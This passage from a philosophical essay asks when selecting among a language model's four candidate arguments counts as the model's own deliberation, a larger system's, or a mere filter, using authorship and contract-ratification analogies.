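Suppose an author writes four versions of a foreword and asks an assistant to choose one. If she signs the chosen version without reading it, she is responsible for it but hasn't deliberated about which to use. If she reads only that version and agrees with it, its argument and conclusion can become her own, but she has no reason to prefer it to the others. If she reads all four and keeps the assistant's choice, she has deliberated, with the assistant's choice as a recommendation.

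Contract law allows a stronger kind of adoption. When someone signs a contract on another person's behalf without authority, the other person can often ratify it later, though they usually have to know the important facts first. The law then generally treats the contract as authorised from the start. Responsibility can extend backwards in this way because people assign it, but deliberation is an activity, and an author's later approval can't change who carried it out.

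A program could look for endorsement by showing B to the network again and asking whether it agrees. A "yes" would be weak evidence of ownership, since people have defended photographs they didn't choose after researchers secretly swapped them. Asking about all four candidates, each in a separate run, would be more informative. If the network endorses all of them, including C, which contradicts the others, it would have approved whatever the selector kept. If it rereads the letter and rejects B, it is using its own judgment, and a program that acts on the rejection gives the network a part in the selection.

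Endorsing the selection rule in advance can do more to make the selection the agent's own. An author who tells her assistant to choose the version that explains the subject most clearly has set the standard herself. Similarly, a model that can run code can write its own loop, with a selection rule it has given reasons for. That rule is more plausibly the agent's own than one imposed by a developer. But a model that decides to keep the shortest answer has deliberated only about how to choose. When its program returns D, the selection still doesn't involve weighing the arguments about the donation.

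### Three possible verdicts

The argument for ownership runs together three different things that a selection can be:

- **The agent's own deliberation.** The agent has access to the competing considerations, compares them and chooses because of them. The network that reads all four arguments can meet this standard if its answer really depends on what they say.
- **Deliberation by a larger system.** Several parts do the weighing between them, and the network that wrote the candidates is only one of these parts. This would be true if the editor sent objections to the network, received replies and chose in the light of both.
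- **A filter on the agent's output.** The selection changes which answer the clinic receives without comparing the reasons for the alternatives. The die, the length rule and the vote counter all do this.

When the editor silently picks one of the four arguments, the deliberation is the editor's, and the model only supplies drafts. The reward model is harder to classify. When it scores each candidate separately, it acts as a filter, though one that may be sensitive to reasons. If it read all four together and used a fact from C as evidence against B, it would be weighing them, and the system containing both the model and the reward model could be deliberating.

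Someone who identifies the agent with the whole system will treat that last case as the agent's own deliberation. The disagreement is partly about where to draw the agent's boundary, and the facts about the processing can be the same either way. But a filter isn't deliberation, even if it is counted as part of the agent.

The verdict also affects how the clinic's director could find out why the system gave its advice. If a reward model made the selection, the director would have to ask what the company trained it to score highly and test how its scores change. If the network read all four arguments, the director could ask in the same conversation why C did or didn't affect its choice, then check the explanation by rerunning the comparison without C.
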